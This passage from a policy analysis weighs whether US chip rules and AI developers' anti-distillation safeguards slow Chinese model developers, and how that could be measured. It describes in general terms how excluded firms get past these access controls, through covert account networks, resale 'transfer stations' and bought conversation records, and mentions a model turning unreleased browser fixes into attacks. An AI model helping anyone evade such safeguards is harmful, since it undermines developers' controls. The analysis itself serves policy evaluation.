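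American policy on selling chips is also hard to reconcile with the new strictness on renting them. Since BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January, Nvidia can apply for case-by-case approval to sell customers in China its H200 chip, which has the same TPP as the H100, subject to a volume cap and other conditions. For Washington, renting has an advantage over such a sale because the operator can cut off a tenant's access to the chips, which is impossible once they are in China. BIS could respond by approving well-supervised rentals, which the case-by-case review permits.

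An operator in Malaysia might instead install Chinese chips and keep its Chinese customers. BIS has tried to discourage that too, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules. An operator that sells only to Chinese companies and buys nothing from American suppliers may take the risk.

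## Judging whether the restrictions slow rival developers

Refusals of access, filters on reasoning and rules on rented chips slow a Chinese developer if its models come out later, or weaker, than they would have without those restrictions. Nobody can observe that alternative, so companies and officials point to things they can count, such as blocked exchanges or missed release dates. These figures can overstate how much a restriction slows rivals, and some can understate it.

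### Blocked exchanges

Anthropic disclosed about 16 million covert exchanges with Claude in February 2026 and about 190 million in September. Chinese developers may have greatly increased their use of Claude despite the bans that followed the first disclosure. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting covert use, and it named seven firms in September, compared with three in February.

A count of detected exchanges cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose operators make 100 million covert exchanges in spring and the developer detects 20% of them. In autumn they make only 60 million, but the developer detects half. Its count rises from 20 million to 30 million, although covert use has fallen by 40%. Worse detection could likewise lower the count even if covert use had not fallen. OpenAI's account closures, which became more frequent over the summer, are just as hard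 to interpret.

A developer could hire testers to run covert networks of accounts, then use the results to estimate how many real networks it misses. If its investigators found 30 of 50 test networks without knowing about the test, the developer could assume that they also find about 60% of real ones. That figure would be too high if real operators are more skilled than the testers.

Two developers could also compare their lists to estimate how many operators there are. If Anthropic had found 50 operators and OpenAI 40, with 20 on both lists, Anthropic would have caught half of those OpenAI knew about. That suggests a total of about 100 (50 × 40 ÷ 20), if all operators use both companies' models and each company finds them independently. In practice the companies share warnings, which puts more names on both lists and makes the estimate too low.

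The count also misses bought conversation records, such as those SenseTime used. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites such purchases as a reason distillation is hard to stop entirely. A laboratory that switched from false accounts to bought records would continue training but no longer appear in the count.

A firm refused access could also switch to another developer's model. After Anthropic tightened its safeguards, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* attributes this to anonymous sources quoted by The Information and notes that no public technical evidence supports it. If the report is true, Anthropic's reported 90 to 99% fall in harvested data overstates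 what the two laboratories lost.

### The price of illicit access

If bans and identity checks made accounts scarce, transfer stations would have to charge more. Their prices therefore reflect the difficulties of all operators, including those that no developer has detected. In May 2026 Qian put the usual price at 70–90% below Anthropic's. A single figure can't show a trend, but it means that excluded customers were paying less for Claude than permitted ones.

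A station's price helps in judging the restrictions only if the product stays the same. If a station charges 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude but only 70% of the answers come from Claude, the customer pays 20 cents for each dollar's worth of the real model. A station under pressure might replace more of Claude's answers with another model's and leave its price unchanged. The price can also rise because a new model attracts more customers, or fall because the station earns more from selling customers' records.

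An investigator could send the same questions to the same stations every week, compare the answers with those from the official API, and record the price per genuine answer. The 2026 audits of intermediaries used most of this method, but not on the stations that mainly serve customers in China.

Even a steep rise in the price of answers might not deter a large laboratory. If the price rose from 5 cents to 50 cents an answer, a million answers would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000. That is still less than a tenth of the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek's reported training run for V3 would have cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. A higher price would do more to exclude students and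 small firms.

### Missed dates and longer intervals

The strongest evidence so far that the restrictions are slowing anyone is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had not yet released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on rented chips could delay both until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

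Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, which summarises the Reuters report, adds that Moonshot could not find enough capacity in China to make up the loss.

| Moonshot's major models | Release | Time since the one before |
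|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K4 | Could slip to around mid-2027 | About a year |

This is better evidence than a count of blocked exchanges because it concerns the rivals' own products and does not come from Anthropic or OpenAI. It is still weak, because all the sources are anonymous and only one connected the delay to the safeguards. Someone close to a company that has missed a deadline might prefer to blame American countermeasures rather than its engineers. Reuters also published its report four days before the end of November.

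The longer interval forecast for Moonshot assumes that it loses all overseas computing. The November rule would not cut off all of it, since the rule applies only above a threshold and lets operators apply for licences. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. But GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, so the effect may be large even without a complete cut-off.

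Several causes could have combined to delay GLM-5.5. Its planned 3 trillion parameters are four times the 750 billion in Zhipu's existing model, and a model that much larger is harder to train with or without restrictions. The chip rule took effect only a week before the Reuters report, so it can explain a further delay better than it can explain the missed date. A developer may also finish a model but delay its release. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek postponed a launch because it lacked the capacity to serve its users properly.

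The length of an interval also depends on which releases one counts. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and K2.6 in April 2026, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The effect of safeguards may appear sooner in such intermediate versions than in flagships. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Limits on rented chips mainly affect pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

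The gaps between Zhipu's intermediate releases give a rough check on whether the company has slowed. In Epoch AI's data, 83 days passed between GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, and less than two months between each of the next two pairs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August 2026, so that model was available by then. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November, at least 94 days later. That is the longest wait since GLM-4.6, but only slightly longer than the earlier 83 days, and Zhipu spent some of the time on a new design. The company says this design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, the flagship's delay set Zhipu back less than the missed date suggests.

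Even if safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, this wouldn't show that refusing customers works. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning from everyone, including permitted American customers, and OpenAI still sells to Chinese groups' subsidiaries in Singapore. A developer with no ownership test could therefore have caused the same delay. Faster bans and identity checks are closer to refusing access, but the person who spoke to Reuters described the safeguards only in general terms.

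### How much rivals learn from American models

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In results carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, it found that distillation from American models has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming work, then trained a smaller model to make such plans.

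Chinese companies have built software to automate distillation, and specialists prepare the material for it. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, though the policy documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

The review is good evidence that the practice is common. It is weaker evidence of how much the practice contributed to the leading Chinese models, because the projects Reuters describes mostly trained smaller models for particular tasks. By February 2026 GPT-4o was also well behind the best American models.

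A US official, speaking of the leading models, called industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original changes to its architecture, not distillation.

The White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a more specific claim in July 2026, in a post quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Fable is unlikely to have contributed much, because it had been available for only three days before July, when Moonshot released K3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance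 uplift it gives* that Fable as a teacher model probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models, but Lambert's newsletter Interconnects says distillation contributed to K3 to "a relatively small degree" at most.

#### What a given number of exchanges can teach

When Anthropic made its first accusations in February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates worked examples. Lambert concluded that the Moonshot and MiniMax total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. His conclusion about DeepSeek may no longer hold, since Anthropic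 later attributed 80 times as many exchanges to the company in two weeks of July.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. It also reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. These figures suggest that Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99% may not be enough. If MiniMax's 100 billion tokens were all useful reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than the 4 billion needed for R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

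How much a student model learns also depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. On a set of difficult science questions, the larger student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. Both tests measured skills that distillation transfers well, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling many facts.

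Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a rival's computing three times as productive, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Measured in doublings, that closes about half the gap (1.6 of 3.3 doublings). On this assumption, distillation could be the largest single factor in closing the gap, even though other factors would have to close the remaining half. The US official and the people who disagreed with him may therefore differ more in emphasis than in substance.

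Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. Leading models now gain more of their ability from reinforcement learning, which depends on a model's own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace most of it. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems, and needs good examples to start from. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. If a smaller or open-weight model works nearly as well, losing access to Claude does little to slow a developer.

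In OpenAI's experiment on hidden reasoning, according to OKdiario, the student model that had seen only summaries did better after further training than the one trained on the exact reasoning, except at the highest amount of computation tested. Hiding reasoning may therefore limit some uses of a distilled model more than others.

### The distance between open and closed models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average between January 2023 and October 2025. The average has been four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. The gap in scores grew from about seven points to eight.

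The change came after Anthropic introduced its ownership test in September 2025, but there are good reasons not to attribute it to the test. A difference of one month is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would be weaker than GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, and at the top it would match or beat GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models equally and cancels out in a comparison, but a one-month difference is still hard to distinguish from chance.

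The average can also move for reasons unrelated to access. It grows if an American developer brings a release forward, or if a Chinese company stops publishing its best weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* noted signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Chip controls and research breakthroughs affect the gap too. The main safeguards against extracting reasoning and the rule on rented chips all came after May, so they can't explain a change that Epoch AI had already measured.

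The individual scores show no sign that the ownership test slowed Zhipu or Moonshot in the test's first months. Zhipu gained about 1.4 points a month from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.1 in April 2026. Moonshot gained about 1.1 a month from K2 Thinking to K2.6, and OpenAI gained about 1.0 a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The scores are too uncertain to rank the three companies, and the Chinese firms might have gained faster without the test. But a large effect would have been surprising, because many Chinese users kept their access to Claude.

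Newer figures mostly cover particular skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking abilities in July 2026, and Epoch AI published two more comparisons, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured it, and when published | What the test covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
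| AISI, earlier internal tests | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures show the lag in hacking shrinking by mid-2026. Epoch AI used different tests, so its October result doesn't establish that the lag then grew again. The lag in general ability may also have changed since May. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues described the two months to late August as a breakout period for open models, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 became able to do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

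A lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60, and the lag did not show how long open models would need to reach that level. A US government assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open one.

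Interconnects argues that Chinese laboratories prepare for public benchmarks in a way that makes their models seem somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Even if the lag stays constant, the danger can grow. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A closed model could do this six months earlier, but that lag does not protect users whose browsers are still vulnerable.

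### A better test

A fairer test would compare developers that depend heavily on a restricted resource with those that depend on it less, before and after each restriction. If all Chinese developers slow down equally, the cause may be something they share, such as a shortage of electricity or a hard research problem. If those that depend on overseas chips slow down more after the chip rule, the rule is a more likely cause.

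Analysts say the main developers differ in their access to chips and data. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, predicts that the loss of distillation will be a temporary setback that hurts independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have more data from their own products.

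| Developer | Likely harm from losing American outputs | Likely harm from losing overseas chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Larger | Larger |
| Alibaba | Smaller | Larger |
| Zhipu and DeepSeek | Larger | Smaller |

If output protections matter most, Alibaba should slow down less than the other three firms. If the chip rule matters most, Zhipu and DeepSeek should slow down less than the other two. However, the table may understate how much two of the firms depend on what is restricted. Anthropic attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to anyone else, so Alibaba may depend on Claude more than its size suggests. The person who told Reuters that the chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 evidently thinks Zhipu needs overseas chips too. Researchers would have to measure how dependent each firm was before the restriction, because a firm that has since found a substitute will look as if it never needed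 the original.

Analysts should also measure how quickly models improve in ability, since a developer can meet a deadline by releasing a weaker model. Suppose that, before the chip rule, firms that depend on overseas chips and firms that don't both gained 1.2 points a month on a general index of ability. After the rule, the dependent firms gain 0.7 points a month and the others gain 1.0. The dependent firms have slowed by 0.5 and the others by 0.2, so the estimated effect is a slowdown of 0.3 points a month. Looking only at the dependent firms would have given an estimate of 0.5.

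This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same course, and that a restriction on one doesn't affect the other. The second assumption is doubtful because Chinese developers learn from each other. In aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, sources described DeepSeek's open releases as a base on which other Chinese laboratories build. If a restriction slowed DeepSeek, those laboratories might slow down too, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. American developers may also build on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

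OpenAI introduced models with stronger protections on 17 November 2026, two days before the chip rule took effect, so a simple comparison of October with December could not separate their effects. Chan's distinction helps because protections should first slow intermediate releases and particular skills, while the chip rule should slow the next flagship models. Researchers could also check whether progress slowed most in skills that the firms had been distilling, such as programming with software tools.

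The comparison would cover only four or five developers, so one failed training run could change the result. Moonshot might release just one or two flagships by the end of 2027, so the comparison would need to include intermediate models too. It would also have to run long enough to detect any recovery. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A restriction that slowed them in 2027 might therefore look counterproductive by 2030.

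None of these comparisons would separate the effect of refusing a customer from the effect of hiding the model's reasoning. A developer could test the effect of refusal directly by giving two teams the same student model, budget and deadline. One team would collect answers through an ordinary account, while the other could use only the routes open to an excluded firm, such as transfer stations. Each team would train its student on the answers, and both students would take the same private tests. The difference in scores would show how much refusal hinders a distiller, including the effect of banned accounts and fake answers. The second team would have to pay some of the resellers that the developer is trying to shut down, and a small team might be less resourceful than Moonshot or Alibaba.
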